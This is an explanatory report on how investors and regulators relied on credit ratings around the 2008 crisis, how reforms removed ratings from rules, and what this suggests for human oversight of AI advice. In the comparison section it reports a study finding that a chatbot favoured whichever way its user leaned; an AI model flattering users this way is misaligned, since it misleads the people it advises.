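Investors had some reason to rely on ratings. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) found in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* that the agencies gave high ratings to a smaller fraction of a deal when its loans were riskier, so the ratings contained useful information. But the agencies' standards slipped between 2005 and mid-2007, just when an investor who had learned from experience to trust ratings would have trusted them most.

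Researchers can use yields to test how far buyers relied on ratings. The yield is the return an investor gets at the price paid, and buyers demand a higher yield when they see more risk. If buyers consider only the rating, two otherwise similar AAA securities should have the same yield even if one contains worse loans. If buyers do their own research, the security with worse loans should have a higher yield, and yields should help predict which securities later fail.

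Manuel Adelino (2009) ran this test on mortgage-backed securities. Below AAA, securities with higher initial yields were more likely to be downgraded and to default later than others with the same rating. Buyers of these securities evidently knew something the ratings left out. Among AAA securities, initial yields did not predict later performance. Since most of the money was in AAA securities, the buyers who checked least for themselves seem to have held most of the market.

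That result makes sense if research is costly. A buyer of a BBB slice expects some losses and has good reason to examine the loans. A buyer of an AAA slice can rely on the rating instead, and may have chosen AAA to avoid examining the loans.

But AAA buyers did consider some information besides the rating. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) compared securities from large and small issuers during the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Large issuers bring an agency more business, so the agency has more reason to please them. Their securities had higher initial yields than similar ones from small issuers, even among AAA slices, and later lost more of their value. Some buyers apparently suspected that large issuers got generous ratings. This is compatible with Adelino's result, because a buyer can notice who issued a security without knowing which of its loans are bad.

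In *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011) compared securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records. Securities with better ratings had higher prices, even after the researchers controlled for many known features of each security and its loans. But the part of the rating that these features couldn't explain was much worse at predicting defaults than at predicting prices. In these preliminary results, prices followed ratings more closely than the ratings' accuracy justified.

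This looks like overreliance, but capital rules could also explain it. A bank that can hold less capital against a security with a better rating should pay more for it, even if the bank knows that the rating gives no information about the loans. Prices alone can't show whether a buyer trusted the rating or only wanted the lower capital requirement.

Research on corporate bonds suggests that the need for a rating can matter a great deal. Dion Bongaerts, Martijn Cremers and William Goetzmann (2012) studied why companies pay for a third rating when they already have two. The third rating added little information about default. It mainly served to make a bond eligible for regulated investors, and it substantially affected prices near the boundary between investment grade and junk.

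Investors' behaviour after an earlier failure suggests that belief mattered too. In 2002 and 2003 the agencies downgraded many CDOs built from risky corporate bonds. Investors largely stopped buying this type of CDO, and by 2003 sales had fallen to 2.4% of their 2000 peak. Yet they kept buying other CDOs rated by the same agencies, and total CDO sales rose from $157 billion in 2004 to $552 billion in 2006. They seem to have blamed the product more than the rating method.

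The regulators who might have noticed investors' shared mistake also relied on ratings. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that many regulators, including the SEC, had assumed investors could always sell AAA securities easily. Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs* quotes her admission that "such reliance was mistaken."

### Sales that followed a downgrade

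Hardwiring also affects investors who already hold a security. If its rating drops below a cut-off, they may have to find more capital or sell, whatever they think the security is worth. Because they all face the same cut-off, they may have to do so at the same time.

NAIC's figures show how strong this pressure could be. If its grades had continued to follow the agencies' ratings at the end of 2009, life insurers would have needed more than $14 billion in capital for mortgage securities, up from about $2 billion. The regulators avoided this increase by estimating the losses on each security separately.

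The clearest evidence that such rules cause sales comes from before the crisis. Andrew Ellul, Chotibhak Jotikasthira and Christian Lundblad (2011) studied insurers' trades in corporate bonds that the agencies had downgraded from investment grade to junk. Insurers closer to their regulatory capital limits were more likely to sell. Prices fell and later recovered for the bonds that insurers were under most pressure to sell, which suggests that the sales had pushed prices below what the bonds were worth.

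It matters that the drop was temporary, because a bond's price wouldn't be expected to recover if bad news alone had lowered it. The effect also seemed larger when insurers were struggling and other potential buyers were short of money. These were ordinary corporate bonds, though, and their ratings had not all failed at once.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that the mass downgrades that began in mid-2007 triggered sales of securities that had lost investment grade. It called the July 2007 downgrades the most immediate cause of the crisis. That is probably an overstatement, because by the subcommittee's own account mortgage delinquencies were already soaring and the securities were already plummeting in value, forcing the agencies to act. Still, an investor who had judged a security sound independently of its rating could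 lose money when others had to sell it.

### When analysts overruled the model

A rating agency's committee is supposed to catch what its model misses. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012) tested how well this worked by comparing the AAA slices of 916 CDOs with the sizes that a leading agency's main model supported. The agency often made adjustments outside the model, which enlarged the AAA slices. These adjustments tended to be bigger where the model supported only a small AAA slice.

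Suppose the model supports an AAA slice of $70 in the pool of 100 loans, leaving $30 below it to absorb losses, but the committee allows $80, leaving only $20. In a slump with 37 defaults, the $70 slice would lose $7, or 10%, while the $80 slice would lose $17, or 21%.

Griffin and Tang could not explain these adjustments by the likely reasons for making them, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. This suggests that the analysts were not simply correcting for strengths that the model ignored. Their discretion made the ratings worse, much as most judges' discretion did in Angelova's study of bail. Because the adjustments tended to favour larger AAA slices, pooling many of them would not have cancelled the error.

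The analysts also had a reason to err toward high ratings. The Senate inquiry found internal emails showing that agency staff knew their ratings would not hold and delayed tougher criteria to "massage the … numbers to preserve market share". After the agencies updated their models, they often failed to apply them to existing securities. Leaving the final decision to a person offers little protection if that person's employer earns more when they approve.

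### What caused the losses

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that legal requirements to hold AAA or investment-grade assets put pressure on the rating agencies to inflate ratings. An investor whose rules require investment grade can't buy risky corporate loans directly, but can buy the AAA slice of a CDO made up entirely of such loans. Arrangers therefore had ready buyers for highly rated securities made from low-rated assets.

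However, regulation explains the demand for high ratings better than the demand for AAA ratings in particular. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that money market funds could also hold AA securities, and that the risk of default differed very little between the two grades. Yet AAA slices typically made up 70% to 85% of a deal, and AA slices were scarce. Basel II, the international rules that tied banks' capital to ratings, was still not compulsory for American banks in mid-2008. Part of the demand for AAA probably came from investors who took it to mean "riskless", though no rule required them to.

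Another possible cause is that issuers pay the agencies for their ratings. The Senate inquiry found that an agency could earn up to $750,000 for rating a CDO and $135,000 for a mortgage-backed security, and risked losing those fees if it angered an issuer. An issuer can also "shop" for ratings by asking several agencies and using the most favourable.

Issuers can inflate their ratings by shopping among agencies, even if every agency is honest. In *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) apply this idea to the crisis. In their theory, each agency reports an unbiased estimate, but the estimates disagree more when a security is complex. Suppose two agencies make independent errors with a typical size of one notch. An issuer that always publishes the better rating gains about 0.6 of a notch on average. If complexity increases the typical error to three notches,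 the gain rises to about 1.7 notches.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found some signs of ratings shopping. Among similar tranches, those rated by only one agency were about six percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those rated by three. Tranches that only S&P had rated did worst. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt had assumed no correlation between companies in different industries, an assumption that analysts at Wachovia, a bank, called "outdated and implausible" in 2005.

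But only about 6% of the tranches had a single rating, and more than 80% had two or three, so shopping of this simple kind can't account for most of the failure. The test also stops in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. And the risk of losing issuers to competitors could have made all the agencies more lenient, which would have inflated the ratings of tranches with several ratings too.

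Investors' wish for higher returns also played a part. CDO slices paid more than corporate bonds with the same rating, so investors evidently saw some extra risk or inconvenience in them. A fund manager allowed to buy only AAA securities could still earn the extra return by buying AAA-rated slices. Such a manager was using the rating as permission to take a risk that the client might have refused, rather than naively following advice.

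The list of firms that lost money partly supports this. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch arranged CDOs and were better placed than almost anyone to examine the contents, yet they had some of the largest losses. They may have believed the ratings, kept slices they couldn't sell, or liked the return on an asset that needed little capital. Only the first is overreliance in the sense of accepting wrong advice.

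The remaining explanation is honest error in the models. Even a small error could be enough, since in the mortgage pool example, a correlation of 0.09 between loans instead of zero raised the risk from one in 1,200 to one in ten. American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide for decades, so recent data contained little sign of how closely defaults could move together. CDOs also had similar structures, so a mistake in one model affected many of them.

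But the error could have been foreseen. In a 2003 book, Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai warned that common models left out how an economy-wide shock makes many borrowers default together, and that investors might be underestimating model error. Moody's recognised that CDOs were becoming concentrated in mortgages and introduced a new method in 2004 to address this. But a rough calculation by Arturo Cifuentes, an expert on CDOs, suggested that the new method's assumptions were more relaxed than the old one's.

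These explanations reinforce one another. Issuers will take their business to an agency whose model they know is too lenient, even if the agency made the mistake in good faith. Rules and mandates then give investors a reason to buy the securities it rates highly, and the extra return gives them a reason not to question the ratings too closely. None of these studies estimates what share of the losses each cause explains, and it would be hard to do so.

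### Partnoy's case and the reply

Partnoy titled a 2010 book chapter "Overdependence on Credit Ratings Was a Primary Cause of the Crisis". In the 1980s and 1990s, most scholars thought that rating agencies succeeded because of their reputation for good information, much like film critics. From 1999, Partnoy argued that the agencies sell something closer to a licence, because a rating gives a borrower access to regulated investors and is therefore valuable even if it contains almost no information.

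His view explains more easily than the reputation theory how the agencies survived their mistakes. They rated the energy company Enron investment grade until shortly before its bankruptcy in 2001, yet by 2006 they were earning close to $5 billion a year from issuers. Readers might abandon a film critic with such a record, but investors who need a recognised rating can't simply stop using one.

The main reply is that other ratings held up. Claire Hill, a law professor, argued in 2004 that the agencies did a good job of providing information, and corporate bonds support this argument considerably. In 2002, after a wave of bankruptcies, Moody's downgraded 30% of corporate bonds at least once, but by an average of only 1.8 notches. In 2008 the average was 2.2 notches, compared with 5.6 for structured securities. The 2008 data end a week after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, so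 they miss the worst of the recession. Ratings of bonds from American cities and states had if anything been too harsh, and in 2010 Moody's and Fitch raised many of them to match the scale for companies.

Rules and mandates gave corporate ratings legal force too, and corporate issuers also paid for them, so neither legal force nor payment by issuers is enough on its own to make ratings unreliable. The mortgage ratings also depended on untested models and on a few banks that brought the agencies a lot of repeat business. Dependence on ratings better explains why so many institutions held the same securities when the ratings failed, and why some had to sell together.

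The comparison with corporate bonds also shows that dependence on ratings is most dangerous when investors have little other evidence. An investor who doubts a company's rating can check it against the share price, published accounts and many decades of data on defaults, but a buyer of a new CDO had little to check the rating against except another agency's rating, which was usually the same.

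## What changed when ratings were removed from the rules

After the crisis, regulators tried to reduce investors' dependence on ratings by removing them from the rules. The agencies kept publishing ratings and investors could still use them, so ratings that had been partly compulsory became advice again. If investors had followed ratings only because the law rewarded it, they should have followed them much less after the reforms. The change should have had a smaller effect if investors also followed ratings out of trust, habit or fear of blame.

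### What the reforms required

Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance* describes two principles that the Financial Stability Board published in October 2010. The first is that regulators should remove references to ratings "wherever possible" or replace them with a suitable alternative. The second is that banks and investors should make their own credit assessments and not rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings.

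The US Congress had gone further that July. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis, required every federal agency to remove all references to credit ratings from its regulations and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness it thought appropriate. By 1997, American regulations on securities, banking, property and pensions had contained more than 2,000 such references. The work took the SEC 13 years. A commissioner's statement (SEC, 2023) described a rule adopted that June as the final step.

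The EU's 2013 regulation on rating agencies was more cautious. It required financial firms to make their own assessments instead of relying solely or mechanistically on ratings. It also set a 2020 target for deleting references to ratings from EU law, provided suitable alternatives existed.

*Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016) describes several ways American agencies replaced ratings. Bank regulators supplied formulas for securities made by pooling loans, and used country risk grades from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for government debt. But the most common replacement was a definition in words. Since January 2013, a national bank has been allowed to buy a bond only if it determines that default is unlikely and expects full repayment on time. *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings* (2012), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of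 the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, explains that banks may still use ratings but may not rely on them exclusively.

The OCC's *Due Diligence Requirements for Investing* adds that a bank may leave much of the analysis to third parties, but its managers may not delegate responsibility for the decision. This is in effect a human-in-the-loop rule for ratings. Banks should do more analysis when a security is more complex, even if it looks very safe, which is the check that buyers of AAA slices had tended to skip. But nobody has to form a judgment before looking at the rating, so a manager could start from the rating, collect some evidence that agrees with it, and satisfy the rule without having thought independently.

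It is unclear how much this changed in practice. The OCC said dropping ratings did not substantively change the standard for buying a bond. Community Banking Connections' *Investing in Securities Without Relying on External Credit Ratings*, an article for small banks, described a shift from fairly passive oversight of credit risk to active analysis. Small banks complained that larger ones could afford such analysis more easily.

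Mollengarden argues that the law didn't fit the problem Congress had identified. Congress's complaint was that investors relied on ratings too much, which implies that some reliance is sensible, but the law told agencies to remove every reference to them. Some agencies also put little in place of the ratings. One deleted its rating requirement without replacing it, and the OCC's definition says that a borrower has "adequate capacity" to pay if default is unlikely, which is close to a tautology.

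Such wording can also be less precise than a rating. Soroushian notes that the international Basel II rules sorted corporate bonds into four risk groups, while the American version of the later Basel III rules has only one. A bank therefore needs as much capital for a very safe company's bond as for a much weaker company's, which gives it a reason to prefer the weaker company's bond for its higher yield.

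Ratings also remained in use in several important places. Section 939A doesn't bind the states, which regulate American insurers, and it doesn't cover private contracts. Outside the United States, banks that use Basel's standardised approach still use ratings to calculate their capital. The 2017 version of Basel also sets a minimum capital level, based on the standardised approach, for banks that use their own models (Lugo 2019, *Credit Ratings*). Large American banks complained that foreign competitors could keep relying on the agencies, HousingWire reported.

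### Fund managers' contracts kept their ratings

Investment mandates show what people choose when no regulator requires them to use ratings. In *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2022) searched bond fund prospectuses for references to ratings, including terms like "investment grade" and "high yield" (also called "junk"). In the United States, 90.0% of funds used ratings in 2010 and 94.4% in 2020. In Europe, the share rose from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021.

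These references affected what managers bought. Funds with an investment-grade mandate held 96% of their corporate bonds in investment-grade issues, compared with 60% for funds that didn't mention ratings and 7% for high-yield funds. Managers had good legal reasons to comply. Schwab, a fund company, paid $119 million to settle claims that one of its bond funds had departed from its stated policies.

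Baghai and colleagues give three possible explanations for the increase, which could all be true. The crisis may not have changed sophisticated investors' opinion of ratings much, because most bond funds hold corporate and municipal bonds, whose ratings did not fail as mortgage ratings did. Competition may also have pushed managers to accept written limits on risk, since clients are more willing to hand over money when a contract restricts what the manager can do with it. Ratings may also have remained the convention because everyone already used them, even if something better was available. A client can compare ten funds more easily if all ten describe risk on the same scale.

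The last explanation resembles Morris and Shin's model, in which people give a public signal extra weight because others use it too. Baghai and colleagues suggest that the market could have settled on another measure, such as bond prices, but that no fund gains much by switching alone. If so, removing ratings from regulation would not be enough to stop funds from using them.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show what mandates would have looked like without the reforms. Use of ratings was already growing in the decade before the crisis. A mandate may also mention ratings but leave the manager much freedom within the permitted range. Still, the figures make it unlikely that investors had used ratings mainly because regulators required it.

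### Money market funds and the missing label

Money market funds were a direct test, because regulators removed a numerical limit. Until 2015, a fund could put no more than 3% of its assets into "second-tier" securities, meaning those with the second-highest short-term rating, and could not buy anything rated lower. The SEC then removed both limits but told funds to keep similar credit standards. The ICI, the fund industry's trade body, had warned that dropping ratings could weaken those standards.

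*Cost of monitoring and risk taking in the money market funds industry* (Lugo, 2023) followed 96 prime funds from January 2013 to August 2018. Prime funds lend to companies and banks as well as governments. Their average share of second-tier or lower securities rose from 0.21% before the reform to 0.67% once it was fully in force. An earlier draft reported that about 14% of prime funds were above the old 3% limit by August 2018.

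The end of the 3% limit can explain only part of the increase, because just nine of the 96 funds had ever come close to it before the reform. Lugo attributes much of the change to a less noticeable part of the new rule. Funds had previously labelled each security as first or second tier in their monthly reports, and the SEC now forbade these labels. The ratings were still public, but investors had to look them up.

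To test this, Lugo counted how many people had opened each fund's reports on the SEC's website, adjusting for the fund's size. The most-viewed half of the funds increased their second-tier share by about 0.5 percentage points more than the other half. The effect came from funds sold to ordinary savers, who were the least likely to look up ratings. Funds could still choose to list the agencies' ratings, and the most-viewed funds that did so increased their second-tier holdings less.

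So the label had helped investors supervise the people who managed their money. In Almog's experiment, by contrast, freelancers followed an AI less when an evaluator could see how often they followed it. Whether being watched makes people follow advice more or less seems to depend on what the observer dislikes, which was risky securities for the investors and dependence on a machine for the freelancers' evaluators.

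Lugo looked for evidence that funds had begun to judge credit for themselves and had identified second-tier securities that deserved better ratings, but found none. The funds' departures from the ratings, like the overrides of most judges in Angelova's study, don't seem to have reflected better information.

The increase was small in absolute terms: even afterwards, more than 99% of the average portfolio was first tier. Other rules for money market funds changed at about the same time and caused large withdrawals from prime funds, which needed to offer better returns to keep their customers. The result held in several checks for this effect, including one limited to funds whose size had stayed fairly stable, but it is difficult to separate the effects of these reforms completely.

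### Insurers and the new loss estimates

Insurance regulators stopped using ratings for mortgage securities but kept them for corporate bonds, which allows a comparison between the two. The mass downgrades of 2009 were about to multiply the capital insurers needed. Instead of relying on the ratings, NAIC, the insurance regulators' association, hired the asset manager PIMCO to estimate the expected loss on each security backed by home loans. A year later it hired BlackRock, another asset manager, to do the same for securities backed by commercial property loans. The regulators paid for these estimates, so the modellers did not have to please issuers.

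Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, explain how the new capital charge worked. Leaving aside some rounding into bands,

capital charge = expected loss − discount already taken

The discount is how far below face value the insurer records the security in its accounts. PIMCO might expect a B-rated security to lose 12% of its face value.

| | Approximate capital for a life insurer, as a share of the recorded value |
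|---|---|
| Old system, based on the B rating | 10% |
| New system, recorded at 90% of face value | 1.3% |
| New system, recorded at 88% of face value | close to zero |

Insurers had already marked down most of these securities after the crisis, so the typical capital charge became very small. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, calculated that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage securities, compared with $19.36 billion if regulators had kept using ratings. Becker, Opp and Saidi put the reduction at more than $18 billion by 2010. Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, found a similar reduction, which Ellul gives as $17.6 billion in *Paper Spotlight*.

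The formula covers the loss an insurer should expect but not the chance of a larger one. Becker and Opp give the example of a $100 security with a 5% chance of paying nothing. It is worth about $95, and an insurer that records it at $95 needs almost no capital, although it could still lose the whole $95. Holding so little capital would be reasonable only for an insurer with many such securities that failed independently, and much the same assumption had made the top slices of CDOs look safe.

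Insurers responded by taking more risk in mortgage securities and hardly any more elsewhere. Of the new commercial mortgage securities they bought, 92.5% were investment grade in the two years before the change for those securities and 47.0% in the two years after. For corporate bonds, where ratings still determined capital, the share fell only slightly, from 91.3% to 89.1%.

Insurers also kept securities that they would previously have sold. High-yield securities rose from 22% of their mortgage holdings in 2009, after the first downgrades, to 34% in 2015, while the share in the rest of their bond portfolios stayed close to 5%. Becker, Opp and Saidi confirmed that capital charges influenced these decisions by comparing securities just on either side of the line between two charge bands. Life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a security just inside the band with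 the higher charge.

Holding on may have been a good decision, because mortgage securities recovered strongly after the crisis and an insurer that sold in 2009 would have missed the recovery. Hanley and Nikolova also found that insurers became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities after the reform. The reform had removed the pressure on them to sell together after a downgrade. This is the best evidence that taking ratings out of a rule can stop institutions from acting alike.

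However, the reform also replaced several sources of advice with fewer. From 2015 BlackRock supplied the estimates for both kinds of mortgage security, so an error in its model could affect every insurer's capital at once. Becker and Opp found that the new estimates contained some useful extra information but did not predict defaults better than ratings did. They concluded that the new formula mattered more than the switch from ratings to loss estimates.

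### Fewer companies wanted a third rating

If companies had been buying ratings partly for their legal effect, they should have bought fewer after the reforms. Huang, Svec and Wu (2021) tested this in *The Game Changer* by measuring how often companies issuing bonds paid for a third rating, usually from Fitch. Their sample was 1,283 new corporate bonds from 2006 to 2015, all rated by both Moody's and S&P.

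A third rating is most valuable when the first two disagree about whether a bond is investment grade. One widely used bond index uses the lower of two ratings, or the middle one if there are three. If Moody's rates a bond just above the line and S&P rates it just below, the index treats it as junk. A favourable rating from Fitch would make it investment grade and an unfavourable one would change nothing, so the company has little to lose except the fee.

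Companies became less likely to buy a third rating after the Dodd-Frank Act, especially for bonds near the investment-grade line. When Moody's and S&P disagreed about which side of the line a bond belonged on, Fitch's rating also had much less effect on the interest rate the company paid. This fits the finding by Bongaerts and his co-authors that third ratings had served mainly to make bonds eligible for regulated investors.

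These results are preliminary, and Huang and colleagues were still adding a comparison with bonds not subject to American regulation. The Act also made agencies easier to sue, so Fitch may have become less willing to give companies the favourable ratings they wanted. In that case, demand would have fallen even if the rules had still mentioned ratings.

### Whether the ratings got better

Two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether the Act improved corporate ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared ratings from 2006 to July 2010 with those from the next two years. After the Act, the odds that a bond had a junk rating were 1.19 times as high, holding other factors constant. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating for a bond that didn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades.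 The average fall after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65% for bond prices and from 2.46% to 1.25% for share prices.

Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to the agencies' fear of punishment. An agency risks a lawsuit if it rates a failing company too highly, but not if it rates a company too low. Agencies therefore had a reason to lower their ratings whatever their analysts thought, and investors learned to discount the downgrades. This is evidence about the Act's new penalties, which took effect immediately, rather than about removing ratings from regulations, which mostly happened later.

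In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam studied 1,180 rating events between January 2003 and May 2014 and separated simple companies from complex ones. They counted financial companies, for example, as complex because their risks are harder to analyse. For simple companies, downgrades moved bond prices more after the Act than before the crisis, by about 0.7% to 1.1% depending on how they measured complexity. The effect of downgrades on complex companies' bond prices did not change significantly.

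The two studies probably conflict partly because they use different baselines. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that prices reacted most strongly during the crisis, and they compared the years after the Act with the calmer years before the crisis. Dimitrov and colleagues included the crisis in their earlier period, so reactions might have weakened afterwards even without a new law. They controlled for economic conditions, but it is hard to control fully for an event of that size.

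For simple companies, ratings improved mainly on bonds that insurers and mutual funds held in small amounts. Those investors' rules and mandates still referred to ratings, so a company hoping to sell bonds to them could still gain by paying an agency for a favourable grade, even one that gave investors little information. This is the most direct support for the idea that writing ratings into rules made them worse. It also suggests that removing ratings from only some of the rules brings only part of the improvement.

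But a larger price reaction may mean either that a downgrade contains more news or that investors have become readier to follow the agency. Jankowitsch and colleagues tried to distinguish between these by checking whether bond yields had already signalled the downgrade. For simple companies, yields predicted downgrades less well after the Act, which suggests that the agencies were giving investors more new information. But downgrades would also contain more news for investors if they did less research of their own.

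### Why removal often led to more risk

Companies near the investment-grade line and insurers changed their behaviour. Ratings had directly cost or saved them money. Fund mandates, which the reforms did not change, kept using ratings. Money market funds fit this pattern less well, since few had been near their limit.

Investors took on the extra risk for reasons beyond no longer having to follow an adviser. Regulators sharply cut insurers' capital requirements at the same time, and insurers would probably have bought riskier securities after that cut even if the ratings had stayed. Money market funds lost a label that their customers could easily read. In both cases the rating had also limited risk, and regulators replaced it with a looser constraint.

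Most of these studies measure how much risk institutions took, not whether their choices became more varied. An insurer that relies less on ratings does not necessarily decide more independently. It may start following BlackRock's estimates instead, or buy the same high-yield securities as its competitors because the new formula favours those securities.

### Private ratings and the market in 2026

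Insurance regulators have made ratings matter more for corporate bonds since the crisis. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a 2021 reform that replaced six broad risk categories with twenty narrower ones. Before the reform, a life insurer needed $390,000 of capital for $100 million of bonds whether they were rated AAA or A−, so it had a reason to choose the riskier ones. Afterwards, it needed $160,000 for the AAA bonds and $1.02 million for the A− bonds.

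This made a favourable rating more valuable, and many insurers turned to private ratings, which the SEC defines as ratings that an agency shares with the issuer or a limited number of others but doesn't make public (Callahan, 2025, *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows*). Privately rated bonds rose from about 5% of life insurers' bonds at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024. The shift was largest among insurers whose capital requirements would have risen most under the reform, especially those short of capital.

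Private ratings appear to be more lenient. Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter and found that the privately rated ones had a capital charge 1.9 percentage points lower. Among bonds with the same rating, the privately rated ones also paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest, roughly the usual gap between the lowest investment-grade category and the highest junk category. Investors evidently saw more risk in them than the rating implied. Once the researchers corrected for this leniency, about half of the reform's apparent reduction in risk disappeared.

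The reform explains only part of the growth in private ratings. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that it created $33.3 billion of extra demand by the end of 2024, about 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers held. Companies also had other reasons to borrow privately, and insurers to lend to them.

Whether private ratings are too generous is now a commercial dispute as well as an academic one. The NAIC warned of inflated private ratings in a 2024 report, then withdrew the report in May 2025 amid arguments among the agencies. A paper from Columbia Business School also concluded that private ratings understate risk, and that privately rated bonds have since lost value more often. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), of the rating agency KBRA, published a response, though a rating agency is not a neutral judge of this question.

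State regulators still use the agencies' ratings alongside their own reviews (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026, *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*). But 2026 minutes from the NAIC, the regulators' association, record that it can now use its discretion to overrule grades that normally follow automatically from a rating. How much this matters will depend on how often its analysts use the power and whether they can judge a private loan better than the agency did.

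Taking ratings out of federal rules did not open the main ratings market to many new advisers. In 2012 the three largest agencies issued 96% of all ratings, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody’s and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012). A more recent release from Egan-Jones, a smaller competitor, cites SEC figures showing S&P with 50% and Moody's with 31.7%, which leaves less than a fifth for Fitch and everyone else. These shares count ratings, not money or influence, and a small agency can matter a good deal in a niche such as private ratings.

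### When sentencing guidelines became advisory

A change in American criminal courts gives more direct evidence on whether people's decisions become less alike when a common standard is no longer binding. Federal sentencing guidelines set a range of months in prison based on the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. Judges generally had to stay within that range until January 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Judges must still calculate the range before they decide. The share of sentences inside it fell from about 72% shortly before the ruling to about 62% in 2006 and slightly under half a decade later, although prosecutors had asked for many of the lower sentences. Crystal Yang (2014) linked nearly 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that differences between judges in the same court had roughly doubled since the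 guidelines became advisory. Judges appointed after the ruling seemed less attached to the guidelines than those who had worked under the compulsory system, which suggests that habit had kept some of the earlier judges close to them. The ruling therefore restored some variety, slowly, but much of it is noise for defendants because it depends on which judge they get.

### How AI advice differs from a rating

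Ratings and AI advice both give users a judgment they could not easily make alone, but they differ in ways that affect how errors spread.

| | Public credit ratings | Most AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually pays | The borrower or the arranging bank | The user or the user's employer |
| Form | One of about twenty grades | A score, a recommendation or text written for the user |
| Who can see it | Everyone | The user and perhaps the employer |
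| Suppliers | Three large agencies | A few large companies and many specialised ones |
| Legal force | Considerable, though less than before 2010 | Usually none |

Who pays affects the direction of the errors. A borrower who pays for a rating wants a high one, so pressure on the agency pushes its errors the same way for every investor. A chatbot is under more pressure to please the person asking. Conlon and Schwardmann found that it favoured whichever way its user was leaning, which shifts people who disagree in opposite directions. This is still a fault, but it is less likely to make everyone wrong in the same direction. That protection disappears when all the customers want the same thing, as RealPage's landlords presumably wanted higher rents. It would also disappear if companies could pay to have a chatbot recommend them.

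Ratings use a coarse scale, which makes them easy to compare and to write into contracts but also creates sharp cut-offs, such as the line between investment grade and junk. Written advice about one customer's savings has no such cut-off, and two investors may reasonably interpret it differently. But many AI tools give a score, and an employer can turn any score into a cut-off, as seems to have happened with the pymetrics hiring models.

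Because ratings are public, researchers could count the failures of 2007 and 2008 and compare the agencies. Nobody outside an AI company can easily do the same for millions of private conversations. In this respect AI advice is closer to the private ratings that insurers now buy, whose apparent leniency was hard to see until researchers matched them with public ratings of the same companies. One advantage of private advice is that there is no announcement for everyone to react to at once. But when a company updates its model, the advice to all of its users can change overnight, and they may not know it.

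For both credit ratings and AI advice, the number of suppliers is a poor guide to how independent their judgments are. The rating agencies shared a blind spot about house prices, and the errors of Spiro's three language models were strongly correlated. Starting to use a second chatbot is probably easier than persuading trustees to accept an unfamiliar agency's ratings, but it helps only if the second chatbot makes different mistakes.

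The largest difference between ratings and AI advice is that ratings had legal force and most AI advice does not. The EU's duties on human oversight of high-risk AI discourage giving it legal force, but this difference could still shrink. Regulators gave ratings a legal role because they wanted a simple measure of risk that somebody else had already produced, and a loan model's score would also serve that purpose. Suppose a regulator let a bank hold less capital against loans that an approved model scored as safe. Loan officers could still refuse applicants with high scores or approve those with low scores, but approving a low-scoring applicant would require the bank to hold more capital. The officers would keep the final decision, but the bank would have a new reason to want them to agree with the model.

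## Tests of ways to keep human judgments independent

The most direct way to keep an officer's judgment independent of the model is to collect it before the officer sees the model's recommendation. The bank also has to use that first judgment, because final decisions can still converge if the officer then revises it and the bank keeps only the revised version.

### Judging separately

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure that does this, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree.

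1. A person judges a case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges the same case.
2. If the two answers agree, that answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, judges the case and breaks the tie.

A person supports every final decision, but nobody has to work out whether to trust the AI.

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets of over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. They simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without help. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

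The gain comes from cases in which the first person and the AI disagree.

| | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice: the person switches to the AI's answer | 34% | 20% |
| Tree: the second person sides with the AI | 71% | 53% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. When the AI was right, the second person, who had no answer to defend, reached the correct answer twice as often as people who received advice. At these rates, the tree gets about 21 disputed cases right in every 100 cases overall, compared with about 17.5 for ordinary advice.

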